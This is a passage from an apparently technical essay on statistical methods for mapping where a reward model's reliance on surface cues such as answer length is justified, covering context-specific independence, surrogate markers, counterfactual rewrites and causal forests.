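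So far the calculation has assumed that the model can see whether an answer covers the question. Suppose it cannot, and that for both kinds of request 80% of long answers cover the question but only 40% of short ones do. For short factual questions, the probability of a good answer is then

P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

In the region where length adds nothing once coverage is known, it now predicts quality, with a difference of 32 percentage points. In the graph, the path from length through coverage to quality stays open unless someone observes coverage. The same calculation for explanations gives 0.78 for long answers and 0.30 for short ones.

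| Kind of request | Value of length, coverage seen (points) | Value of length, coverage unseen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0 | 32 |
| Requests for explanation | 30 if covered, 20 if not | 48 |

Whether a model is justified in relying on a cue therefore depends on what other information it has. Favouring long answers to short factual questions is justified for a program that has only word counts, but not for a reward model that processes the full text, provided it can judge coverage.

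Some models will fall between these cases, with the full text in their input but little ability to judge coverage from it. For such a model, some reliance on length makes the scores more accurate. Hermann and colleagues distinguish between how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it. The analyst similarly has to decide whether to set the warrant by what the input contains or by what the model can extract from it. The first choice is better for oversight, because the second would count reliance on length as justified when it results from the weakness that the overseer wants to find.

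The 32 points also depend on why answers are long. Padding a short factual answer does not change whether it covers the question, so the padding deserves no points under the causal standard. If writers learn that the model rewards length, they may pad more, and then long answers will no longer be twice as likely to cover the question.

### Learning the contexts from data

In practice, the analyst has no such table and has to find the contexts from data. *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (Shen, Choi and Darwiche, 2020) describes the traditional method, which is to search for variables that split the data and keep splitting until the outcome in each part is nearly independent of the remaining variables. The result is a tree in which each path describes a region.

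Trees can need many leaves when a context depends on a combination of variables. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three binary variables equal 1. Two contexts are enough to describe this, but a tree needs eight leaves. Their method trains a neural network to predict the outcome. It then sorts the cases by the network's output and splits them at the cut-off that makes the data most likely. It repeats this within each part until the fit to held-out data stops improving. The contexts can take almost any shape, but an overseer could not recognise a region defined as "cases where the network's output exceeds 0.4". For certain networks with binary inputs, Shen and colleagues can convert the cut-off into a logical formula.

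Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, start from a context that the analyst already suspects, such as a patient's sex, and test which variables change in value with it. They grow a large number of randomised decision trees that do not include the context variable. At every split on a variable X, they compute how much information X gives about the outcome Y, once for all the cases that reach the split and once for only those in context c. The score for X is the average over the trees of

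Σ p(t) × |I(Y; X | t) − I(Y; X | t, C = c)|

The sum runs over the splits t that use X, and p(t) is the share of cases that reach split t. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited data and trees, a score of zero in every context means that the value of X never depends on the context.

A context can make X more informative in some branches and less informative in others, and the absolute value keeps these changes from cancelling out. They can cancel out in a simpler method that grows a separate forest for each context and compares the total importance of X. Sutera and colleagues construct a case in which a variable gives either a full bit of information or none, depending on whether a second variable matches the context. The variable gives half a bit on average in both contexts, so the simpler method finds no difference.

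In another of their constructed cases, the task is to recognise a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display. In one context all the segments work, and in the other context three are random. The remaining four behave identically in both contexts, yet each becomes more informative when the other three fail. The importance of the first segment, for example, rises from 0.41 to 0.62. The justification for relying on a cue can therefore change between regions because a different feature has become useless, even though the cue itself has not changed.

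Scores computed from limited data are almost never exactly zero, so Sutera and colleagues shuffle the context labels 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give a higher score. They applied this test to 132 cancer patients whose doctors wanted to locate the original tumour, with sex as the context. Four of the 32 combinations of variable and sex passed the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. In three of the four, none of the shuffles reached the real score. Tissue type and neck involvement, for instance, were less informative in women than in patients overall. Sutera and colleagues say the biological relevance of these results still needs checking.

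Their second medical example is less convincing. They looked for interactions between 32 genes that differ between two subtypes of brain cancer, using 113 tissue samples. With their score, they found 49 interactions in one subtype and 26 in the other, compared with three and four using the simpler comparison of forests. They take this as a sign of greater sensitivity, but 32 genes form 992 ordered pairs, and testing that many at the 5% level would give about 50 positive results by chance in each subtype. Anyone who searches for regions where a cue matters runs the same risk, so a map with many cells needs a correction for multiple tests.

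### Continuous inputs and hidden contexts

All these methods work best with variables that take a few distinct values. With a continuous variable, such as the exact reading level of a request, hardly any two cases share the same value, so an analyst who conditions on one value has no data left. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition*, therefore define independence over a set of values. In their example, X₁ and X₂ lie between 0 and 1, U is random noise, and

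Y = X₁ + U if X₁X₂ < 1/2, and Y = X₂ + U otherwise.

Each variable is irrelevant in one part of the square, and a curve separates the two parts. The older definition can express only some of this. If X₁ is below 1/2, the product is too, so X₂ is irrelevant, but no single value of X₂ makes X₁ irrelevant. The paper's method trains a neural network to divide the square, and models Y separately in each part using only the variables relevant there. It recovered the true divisions in artificial data and in a simulated physical environment.

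Hwang and colleagues also show that if a region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, there is a single smallest set of variables on which Y depends there. Other regions may lack this property. In one of their examples, Y depends only on X₃ within each of two separate squares, so X₁ and X₂ are irrelevant there, but the noise is twice as large in one square as in the other. For the two squares together, an analyst can leave out X₁ or X₂ but not both, because at least one is needed to tell which square a case belongs to. Merging distant regions to shorten a map can therefore make it unclear which cue is irrelevant.

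Regions of this kind also occur in physical tasks. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that pushes a block along a line. An obstacle affects where the block ends up only if the obstacle lies within the next two units of the path, so its position is irrelevant almost everywhere. Their algorithm learns these regions from observed data, and it identified the true causes more accurately than rules of thumb such as physical proximity.

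Sometimes the analyst does not know what the context is. A help service might have changed its instructions to writers one spring without recording the date, and length might have been a good guide only before the change. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, identify two problems with dividing the data into periods or clusters and then testing each one. First, if ten links in a system can each be present or absent, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall contexts to tell apart. Second, the division always contains mistakes, which an independence test can pick up once there are enough data. In their simulations, the results of such methods got worse on large datasets.

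Rabel and Runge propose testing each link directly, with three possible answers: the variables are independent, they are dependent, or they are independent in some parts of the data and dependent in others. Reaching the third answer does not require knowing the exact boundaries between those parts. The method does need some information about how the contexts are arranged, for instance that they form continuous stretches of time, and they note that no method can detect every kind of hidden structure. For a map, the third answer only shows that a region mixes different cases, so the analyst still has to find a property of the input that separates them.

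*Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) tests for independence and estimates where any dependence is concentrated, across contexts and across high and low values of the outcome. Giving the test the correct region improved its results in a controlled benchmark, but learning that region automatically remains future work.

### What is hard to compute

In an ordinary Bayesian network, a computer can check any claim of conditional independence in time proportional to the size of the graph, but context-specific claims are much harder to check. *A Logical Approach to Context-Specific Independence* (Corander et al., 2019) proves that identifying every independence implied by a graph with context labels is coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all graphs. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations*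 (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) similarly proves that, when such independences are present, it is NP-hard to decide that a causal effect cannot be determined from passive observation.

These results matter less for a map than they may seem to, because they concern claims that follow indirectly from many local facts spread across a graph. A map mostly requires the local facts themselves, such as whether length still matters for short factual questions once coverage is known. An analyst can read those from a single variable's table. Filling in that table accurately from limited data is usually the harder task.

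### Surrogate markers and graded warrant

Exact independence is rare in real data, and a cue may be a good proxy in one region but only a fair one in another. Medical researchers face this with surrogate markers, which are measurements used in place of outcomes that are slow, expensive or inconvenient to observe. For example, a trial may count immune cells in the blood instead of waiting to see how many patients die of AIDS. In the map's terms, the marker is a proxy and the outcome is the core feature.

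Knowlton and Parast (2026), in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, estimate how good a marker is for patients with given characteristics x, using data from people whom nobody assigned to a treatment at random. Y(1) and Y(0) are again the outcomes with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding values of the marker. The total effect of the treatment, Δ(x), is the CATE. The residual effect is the part that would remain if the treatment left the marker unchanged:

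Δ_S(x) = ∫ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = s, X = x] dF(s)

where F is the distribution of the marker among untreated patients with characteristics x. The strength of the marker is the share of the effect that it captures:

R_S(x) = 1 − Δ_S(x)/Δ(x)

The help-service table can illustrate the formula, with length as the treatment and coverage as the marker, if we assume that writing more causes answers to cover more. For short factual questions, the total effect is 0.32 and the residual effect is 0, so R_S = 1. For explanations, the total effect is 0.48. The residual effect weights the direct benefits of length by the coverage rate of short answers, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, so R_S = 0.5. Checking coverage instead of quality would therefore capture all of the difference in quality between long and short answers for factual questions, but only half of it for explanations.

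R_S is a share, so it cannot serve directly as the warrant in the gap formula, which must be an amount. A marker can capture 90% of an effect that is too small to matter. R_S instead helps a developer decide where to score the proxy in place of the core feature. Applying it to the cues of AI models extends the medical method.

### Estimating R_S

Knowlton and Parast use a T-learner, which fits two separate models, one for treated people and one for untreated people, and subtracts their predictions. (An S-learner fits a single model with the treatment as one of its inputs. Causal forests are another way to estimate effects that vary.) Their procedure has five steps:

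1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a type of model, such as linear regression or a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves.
3. In the training set, predict the outcome from x separately for each group. The difference between the two predictions for each person in the test set estimates Δ(x).
4. Predict the outcome from x and the marker, again separately for each group, and predict the marker from x among the untreated. Insert the predicted marker value into both outcome models. The difference estimates Δ_S(x).
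5. Compute R_S(x) = 1 − Δ_S(x)/Δ(x), and repeat the estimation on 500 resampled versions of the data to obtain a confidence interval.

The researcher sets a threshold κ for how good a marker must be, preferably in advance. Earlier studies often used 0.5 or 0.75. The marker counts as valid for a type of patient if nearly all the resampled estimates exceed κ, after a correction for the number of patient types tested.

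The procedure requires strong assumptions. A person's observed outcome must equal their potential outcome under the treatment they received. The measured characteristics must account for everything that influences both who gets the treatment and the marker or outcome. Once the marker's value under one condition is known, its value under the other must provide no further information about the outcome. Nobody can check this because no patient experiences both conditions. The averages must change smoothly with x and with the marker, and treated and untreated people must overlap.

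Step 4 requires another assumption because it replaces the marker's full distribution with its average. To show that the resulting error vanishes, Knowlton and Parast assume that the marker's variation among similar untreated patients shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This is odd, since enrolling more patients does not make them more alike. Knowlton and Parast acknowledge that the estimate can be biased if the assumption fails, though in their simulations a slower method that uses the full distribution performed similarly.

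In simulations with 2,000 people and a threshold of 0.5, the 95% intervals from linear models contained the true value 97% of the time when the true relationships were linear. When the relationships were not linear, this fell to 78% and 75% in two settings, while the more flexible models stayed at 97% or above. The procedure almost never classified a weak marker as strong, but it missed many strong ones. The linear models identified between 45% and 58% of the patient types for whom the marker was truly strong, and the flexible models identified between 2% and 25%. Failing the threshold is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is bad, and a map should mark such a region as "not enough evidence" rather than "unjustified use".

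### Haemoglobin A1c as a stand-in for fasting glucose

Knowlton and Parast then applied the method to 3,476 people in a US health survey from August 2021 to August 2023. The outcome was fasting blood glucose, and the marker was haemoglobin A1c, which reflects glucose over a longer period and does not require fasting. Obesity took the place of the treatment, with 1,318 obese and 2,158 non-obese people. The characteristics x were age, sex and total cholesterol. The marker generally captured most of the difference in glucose between the two groups. Its estimated strength was greater for women, younger people and people with high cholesterol.

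For six example patients, they suggested that the marker could replace the glucose test if the lower end of the 95% interval was at least 0.70.

| Age and sex | Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 95% interval for R_S | Marker sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, male | 160 | 0.68 to 1.10 | No |
| 45, female | 220 | 0.86 to 1.46 | Yes |
| 35, female | 250 | 0.74 to 3.29 | Yes |
| 50, male | 180 | 0.75 to 1.15 | Yes |
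| 70, male | 140 | 0.63 to 1.12 | No |
| 30, female | 210 | 0.85 to 1.78 | Yes |

The verdicts differ more than the evidence does. All six intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with a marker that captures the whole effect in every patient. The 65-year-old man misses the threshold by 0.02, while the 35-year-old woman passes even though her interval is by far the widest, extending to 3.29. A ratio above 1 means the residual effect runs opposite to the total effect, and the ratio becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero. Age, sex and cholesterol are also unlikely to capture every relevant difference between obese and non-obese people. A map should print the intervals as well as the last column, because that column alone would suggest a sharp boundary that these data do not support.

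### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can improve a proxy that correlates with the outcome that matters, while the outcome itself gets worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, so regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

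The help service could have this problem too. Suppose the old assistant wrote short answers, 90% of which covered the question, and a new version writes long answers, only 40% of which do. With the probabilities in the worked table, the share of good answers to short factual questions falls from 82% to 42%. For explanations it barely changes, from 55% to 54%, because the benefit of length offsets most of the loss in coverage. An overseer who tracked length, because long answers were better than short ones in the earlier data, would see an improvement in both regions.

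Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways in which the paradox can arise. The treatment may harm the outcome by a route that does not involve the marker. Something unmeasured may influence both the marker and the outcome. For example, if some answers are both longer and better because skilled writers wrote them, making other writers' answers longer does not improve them. Or the treatment may improve the marker in some people and the outcome in others. This third way is a regional problem, since a new assistant might lengthen its factual answers, where length is useless, but not its explanations.

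Knowlton and Parast name conditions that together rule out the paradox. A higher marker value must never be associated with a worse outcome, the treatment must not lower the marker, and the treatment must not harm the outcome by any other route. The last condition is hard to guarantee for a new version of a language model, since training can change many properties of its answers.

If the conditions are in doubt, a researcher can estimate the risk from earlier trials. Existing measures use these trials to calculate the probability that the next one will show a benefit on the marker but harm on the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend these measures to separate groups of patients, since a treatment may be riskier for some than for others. A strong correlation between the two effects across trials does not guarantee safety, because if the typical benefit is small, a modest deviation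 can turn it into harm. A developer could try the same calculation with past versions of a model in place of trials, if people had judged both the proxy and the real quality of each version in every region.

### Regions without overlap

The definition of context-specific independence compares only values of the cue that occur in the context. In the earlier case where every troubleshooting answer is long, length has only one value, so the definition's equation holds automatically. A program that applied the definition literally would report that length is irrelevant to troubleshooting and enter a warrant of zero, although the data contain no short troubleshooting answers to compare with the long ones.

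Such data reveal little about the value of length. Suppose 80% of the long troubleshooting answers are good and there are no short ones. Short answers might all have been good or all bad, so the value of length lies between −20 and +80 points. More long answers would make the 80% more precise but would not narrow this range. A few short answers would help only a little. If there were ten and five were good, the exact 95% interval for the share of good short answers would run from 19% to 81%. Even if the 80% were exact, that would leave the value of length anywhere from about −1 to +61 points.

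Statistical software may hide the problem. If no short troubleshooting answers exist, a T-learner can still fit its outcome model for short answers to data from other regions and extrapolate to troubleshooting, for example along a scale of how technical the request is. The resulting estimate may have a narrow interval, but it depends entirely on the assumption that troubleshooting follows the same pattern.

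To estimate R_S, Knowlton and Parast also require overlap in the values of the marker. If every long answer covered the question and no short answer did, two of the four cells in that row of the table would be empty. The data would contain both long and short answers, but we could not use them to separate the effect of length from that of coverage.

Unlike most of the other assumptions, overlap can be at least partly checked in the data. Before estimating anything, the analyst can count the cases in each cell of each region and mark a region "not enough evidence" if any needed cell falls below a minimum fixed in advance. The developer of a language model can then fill the gaps by having writers produce the missing short troubleshooting answers and judges rate them alongside the long ones. Researchers in the obesity study could not do this, because they could not decide who would be obese.

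## Measuring where the model uses the cue

An analyst can set the warrant for a cue without running the model, but measuring the model's reliance on the cue takes a four-stage experiment. The analyst finds the cues that the model may be using, builds counterfactual pairs for each, runs the model on the pairs, and estimates how each cue's effect varies with the properties of the input. This sequence is a proposal, not established practice.

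### Finding candidate cues

An analyst who tests only the cues they already suspect will miss others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues that text classifiers might use. Its main test case was natural language inference, with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers showed a larger language model batches of training examples without the labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". It had to write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any input, so that the researchers could run every pattern on the whole dataset.

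The language model made 625 proposals. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty programs, which left 172. They kept patterns associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, and selected the ten with the highest scores. These included two known weaknesses of the dataset. Sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), and pairs with negation tend to be labeled "contradiction".

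An association in the data does not show that a model uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore screen each pattern on examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it:

r = P(model predicts the associated label | cue present, correct label is a different one)

They compare r with the rate at which the model predicts that label when the cue is absent. If r is higher, the model may be relying on the cue. For the fictional help service, the equivalent examples are long answers that judges liked less than short ones. This screen requires no new text, and an analyst could run it separately for each kind of request.

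The screen alone is weak evidence, because examples with the cue may differ from those without it in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava follow it with a counterfactual test. One language model edits an example to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. All ten patterns passed the screen on both classifiers, but the counterfactual test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so the screen alone would have overstated RoBERTa's reliance on four patterns.

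The pattern that failed on both classifiers had the strongest association with its label in the data. It combines a word like "always" in one sentence with a word like "never" in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation does not guarantee use. But they had only 27 usable pairs, and they estimate that their test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation in general, which passed. The evidence therefore seems too weak to conclude that the classifiers don't use the pattern.

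The edits preserve the right answer, so under the causal standard, relying on the cue isn't justified in these pairs, and any change in the prediction counts as a gap. This applies even to negation, which Joshi and colleagues classed as a necessary feature. If an editor replaces "did not grow" with "shrank" and the sentences still contradict each other, the prediction should stay the same. The test therefore measures reliance on the word "not" separately from reliance on its meaning.

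The same design explains why none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on film reviews, such as the presence of "excellent" or "terrible", affected BERT's predictions. If the edits kept each review's sentiment, as the method requires, the edited review still contained other evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The result shows that BERT doesn't need those particular words, but it may still use words that express sentiment.

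In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in one example, the editor usually removed them together, so the measured shift is an upper bound on each pattern's effect. The method also misses any cue that a short program cannot detect, such as an arrogant tone.

Ravuru and Srivastava's smaller exercise on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, may be the most useful part of their work for a map. They ran the search separately on each of the benchmark's six subsets and found different patterns. In one subset, length and formatting marked the rejected answers. In another, a teacherly opening mattered more than correctness in mathematics answers. In a third, none of the 95 candidates survived. They did not test a reward model, so these patterns are only candidate cues, but the differences suggest that an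 analyst should search for cues in each region as well as in the pooled data.

### Rewriting twice to remove side effects

Once the analyst has a cue, they need pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue. A language model can produce these pairs by rewriting answers, but its rewrites also differ from the originals in other ways. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been asked to change. If a reward model scores answers with typos lower, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite combines the effect of the cue with the effect of the corrections.

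Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 5.0. The rewriter makes it longer but also corrects the typos, and the new version scores 6.5. The rewriter then shortens this version to the original length, without restoring the typos, and it scores 5.5. The long version scores 1.5 higher than the original, but 0.5 of that comes from correcting the typos. The two rewrites differ only in length, so the 1.0 difference between their scores is the effect of length.

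In symbols, Re(y, 1) is response y rewritten to have the cue, and Re(y, 0) is y rewritten to lack it. For a response that originally lacked the cue, the estimate is

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for one that originally had it,

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

The average of δ over the first group is the effect of adding the cue to responses that lacked it. The average over the second group is the cue's effect on responses that already had it. The two effects can differ, and Reber and colleagues advise researchers to consider which one their question requires. For a map, the judges who set the warrant should see the same two rewrites as the model, never the original.

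Reber and colleagues prove that the averages are unbiased if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add a fixed amount to the reward and do not interact with the cue. If typos hurt long answers more than short ones, for example, the method estimates the effect of length for clean text only.

The first assumption is less likely to hold when the cue is length, because a rewriter may drop a fact when it shortens an answer and invent one when it lengthens it. These errors don't cancel out, and they may be worse in some regions than in others. For example, halving a troubleshooting answer probably removes a step, while halving a padded answer about the capital of Peru removes only padding. An analyst who averages δ within regions therefore needs to read a sample of the rewrites from each region.

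### Comparing the edit with neutral edits

Rewriting twice corrects for side effects that push the score in a consistent direction. But models also react unpredictably to small changes of wording, and an auditor can mistake this for sensitivity to the cue. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, and merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%.

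Yang and colleagues describe every edit as a compound treatment. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the tokens the model processes, and the change in output reflects both. Random assignment does not solve this, because the two changes always occur together. They instead compare the edit with a neutral one that keeps the meaning, which has to change about the same share of the text. In one of their tests, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens went from 5% to 60%.

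They used this comparison to revisit a study by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced clinicians. The data were 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or made the language more colourful. With two Llama models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

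Running the unedited prompt several times to measure random variation in the answers was not an adequate substitute for comparing the edit with a paraphrase. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than this random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a paraphrase did.

These results cast doubt on many audits that report how often an edit changes a model's decision. Without a matched neutral edit, we can't tell how many of the changed decisions in the emergency-triage audits described earlier were responses to gender.

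But a non-significant result does not show that a model ignores the cue. Yang and colleagues point out that their medical samples are small and that a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict. Dividing 100 patient descriptions among ten regions would leave about ten in each, enough to detect only a very large effect.

The choice of measure affects how much an audit can detect. If an edit lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers misses the shift. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked it to identify the profession. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet turning a man's biography into a woman's clearly had an effect, lowering the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm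 of the odds) by about 0.5 on average.

An auditor should record scores or probabilities where the model provides them, and keep the sign of each change. The sign matters because the gap has a direction. Random reactions to wording also tend to cancel in a signed average, whereas a count of changed answers includes them all. For commercial models that do not provide probabilities, the auditor can run each version many times and use the share of runs that give each answer.

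### Why random assignment helps

An auditor cannot measure the effect of length from the help service's existing logs, because long and short answers there may also differ in other ways, a problem called confounding.

*Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives a small example in which confounding makes a treatment with no effect appear to have one. Six people have outcomes of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, whether or not they are treated. The second, fourth and sixth receive the treatment. Their average outcome is 7/6 and the untreated average is 5/6, so the treatment seems to add 1/3. The apparent effect is 1/2 among the first four people and zero among the last two, so the data seem to contain two regions with different effects, although the treatment has no effect in either.

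Researchers who cannot assign the treatment have to assume unconfoundedness:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ W | X

W is 1 for cases with the treatment and 0 for the rest, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption is that among cases with the same measured properties X, treatment is as good as random. The obesity study in the previous section depended on this assumption, which no amount of data can confirm. An auditor who controls the input can make it true by tossing a coin to decide which version of each answer the model gets. The probability of treatment, called the propensity and written e(x), is then 1/2 for every input.

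An auditor can also have the model score both versions of the same answer, whereas a medical researcher cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The auditor can then average the differences between paired scores within each region. If the analyst has named the regions in advance, these averages are enough. A pair counts as +50 when the model prefers the longer version and −50 when it prefers the shorter one, so that the averages match the points in the first table. With 100 pairs from requests for explanation, where the average is 20, the 95% interval would be about 9 points either way.

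Single assignment is still useful when the auditor can't observe both outcomes. Reading one version of an answer affects how a customer judges the other, so an experiment with real users has to show each person only one. An auditor studying many cues at once may also prefer to randomise them together, since testing every combination on every input would take too many runs.

### The R-learner

With one outcome per case, the analyst has to infer the effect by comparing different cases. A known propensity provides a simple way to do this. Wager and Athey (2017), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, give the identity

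E[Y(W/e(x) − (1 − W)/(1 − e(x))) | X = x] = τ(x)

in which τ(x) is the CATE. For e(x) = 1/2, the rule is to double each treated outcome, double each untreated outcome and make it negative, and take the average. This is unbiased but noisy, because doubling the outcomes also doubles all the differences between cases that have nothing to do with the cue.

The R-learner reduces this noise by first subtracting what the analyst would have predicted without knowing whether the cue was present. Nie and Wager introduced it in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017). It chooses the function τ that minimises

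Σ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) τ(Xᵢ)]² + Λ(τ)

Here m(x) is the average outcome over both versions for inputs with properties x, and Λ is a penalty that keeps τ from becoming too complicated. The analyst can estimate m with any good prediction method. The prediction for each case must come from a model fitted without that case, because otherwise the estimate of m would absorb part of the effect.

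*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) rewrites the sum so that its meaning is easier to see:

Σ (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ))² [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))/(Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) − τ(Xᵢ)]²

This is a weighted regression. If e = 1/2, then W − e is either +1/2 or −1/2, and its square is always 1/4. Every case has the same weight, so the weights drop out and, apart from the penalty, the task is to minimise

Σ [±2(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − τ(Xᵢ)]²

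with a plus sign for cases with the cue and a minus sign for cases without it. The analyst can compute ±2(Y − m) for each case and fit an ordinary regression to it.

Suppose that in some region m is 60, a long answer scores 70 and a short one scores 55. The two cases contribute 2 × (70 − 60) = 20 and −2 × (55 − 60) = 10. Their average is 15, the difference between the scores. If the analyst had wrongly set m at 50, the contributions would be 40 and −10, and with m at zero they would be 140 and −110, but the average would still be 15 in both cases. A poor estimate of m therefore does not bias the result when the cue is random, but it makes the individual values far more variable. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) likewise notes that a good estimate of m stabilises the result in trials with e = 0.5.

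When the auditor has both versions of every answer, the method simplifies further. Let d be the difference between the two scores and m their average. The two terms for each pair then add up to (d − τ)²/2, so minimising the sum is the same as regressing d on the properties of the input.

In observational studies the analyst also has to estimate e. In their main result, Nie and Wager prove that, for one family of regression methods, the R-learner still achieves the same error bounds as it would with the true e and m, even when the estimates of e and m converge much more slowly than the estimate of τ. The T-learner lacks this guarantee because errors in either of its two outcome models go directly into the difference between them.

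### Causal trees

The R-learner needs some way to represent τ(x). A tree is a natural choice for a map because its leaves are regions that people can describe. Wager and Athey estimate the effect in each leaf as the average outcome with the treatment minus the average without it. To choose where to split, the algorithm tries the available properties and takes the split that makes the estimated effects on the two sides differ most, allowing for the number of cases on each side. Ihlo and Behr write the criterion as

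n_L n_R / (N(n_L + n_R)) × (τ_L − τ_R)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the left and right, τ_L and τ_R are the estimated effects there, and N is the number of cases in the whole tree.

In the help service, the model's reliance on length was 20 points for explanations, 30 for short factual questions and 0 for troubleshooting. With 1,000 requests in the usual proportions, there are three ways to separate one kind from the other two:

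| First split | Effect for this kind | Effect for the rest | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting requests | 0 | 23.75 | 90.3 |
| Short factual questions | 30 | 14.3 | 51.9 |
| Requests for explanation | 20 | 18 | 1.0 |

The tree first splits off the troubleshooting requests. Separating factual questions from explanations among the remaining 800 requests scores 500 × 300 / (1,000 × 800) × 10² = 18.75. If the tree makes this split too, it recovers the three regions.

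If a minimum improvement of 20 stopped the tree earlier, the tree would put factual questions and explanations in one region, with a reliance of 23.75 points. The model's reliance is justified for one of these and unjustified for the other, as the first table showed. The algorithm cannot distinguish them on that basis because it has information only about what the model does, not what it should do. Regional effect plots, which draw a cue's effect separately in different parts of the input space, have the same limitation when they describe only the model.

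### Honest splitting

Choosing the split with the largest difference favours splits where chance has exaggerated the difference. Suppose the model's reliance is the same everywhere, and the analyst tries splitting the data by each of 20 unrelated yes-or-no properties. If the measured difference between the two sides of each split has a standard error of 5 points, the largest of the 20 differences will exceed 10 points about 60% of the time. If the analyst reports the effects from the same data used to choose the split, the map will contain two regions that do not exist.

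Wager and Athey prevent this bias with what they call honesty. No case may contribute its outcome both to the choice of splits and to the estimates in the leaves. Their double-sample tree works as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data and divide it into halves, I and J.
2. Choose the splits using the outcomes in J. The properties and treatments of the cases in I may also play a part, but their outcomes may not.
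3. Make sure that each leaf contains a minimum number of treated and untreated cases from I.
4. Estimate the effect in each leaf from the outcomes in I alone.

In the example with 20 irrelevant properties, the tree may still make a useless split, but the fresh half of the data will on average show no difference between the two sides. The minimum in step 3 also enforces some overlap. Honesty corrects the estimates in the regions the tree chose, but an analyst who then tests many regions and reports the striking ones can still make false discoveries.

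### From a tree to a forest

A single tree depends heavily on which cases happen to be in its subsample. A causal forest grows many trees on different subsamples and averages their estimates for each input. Wager and Athey redraw the halves for every tree, so the forest uses each case to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others. Averaging also smooths the sharp boundaries of the individual trees.

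Wager and Athey prove that the forest's estimate for a given input approaches the true effect and that its error approaches a normal distribution. The conditions include honesty, overlap, independent cases, average outcomes that change smoothly with the inputs, and subsamples of a suitable size. They estimate the variance by measuring, for each case in the data, how much a tree's estimate tends to rise or fall when its subsample includes that case. The forest's estimate is uncertain if it depends heavily on whether a few cases are present. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

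*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes later software, the package grf, which combines the forest with the R-learner. The software first subtracts the predicted outcome and the propensity. It then weights each case by how often it lands in the same leaf as the input of interest, and estimates the effect from the weighted cases. An auditor who tossed a coin should supply 1/2 as the propensity, because the software otherwise estimates it from the data.

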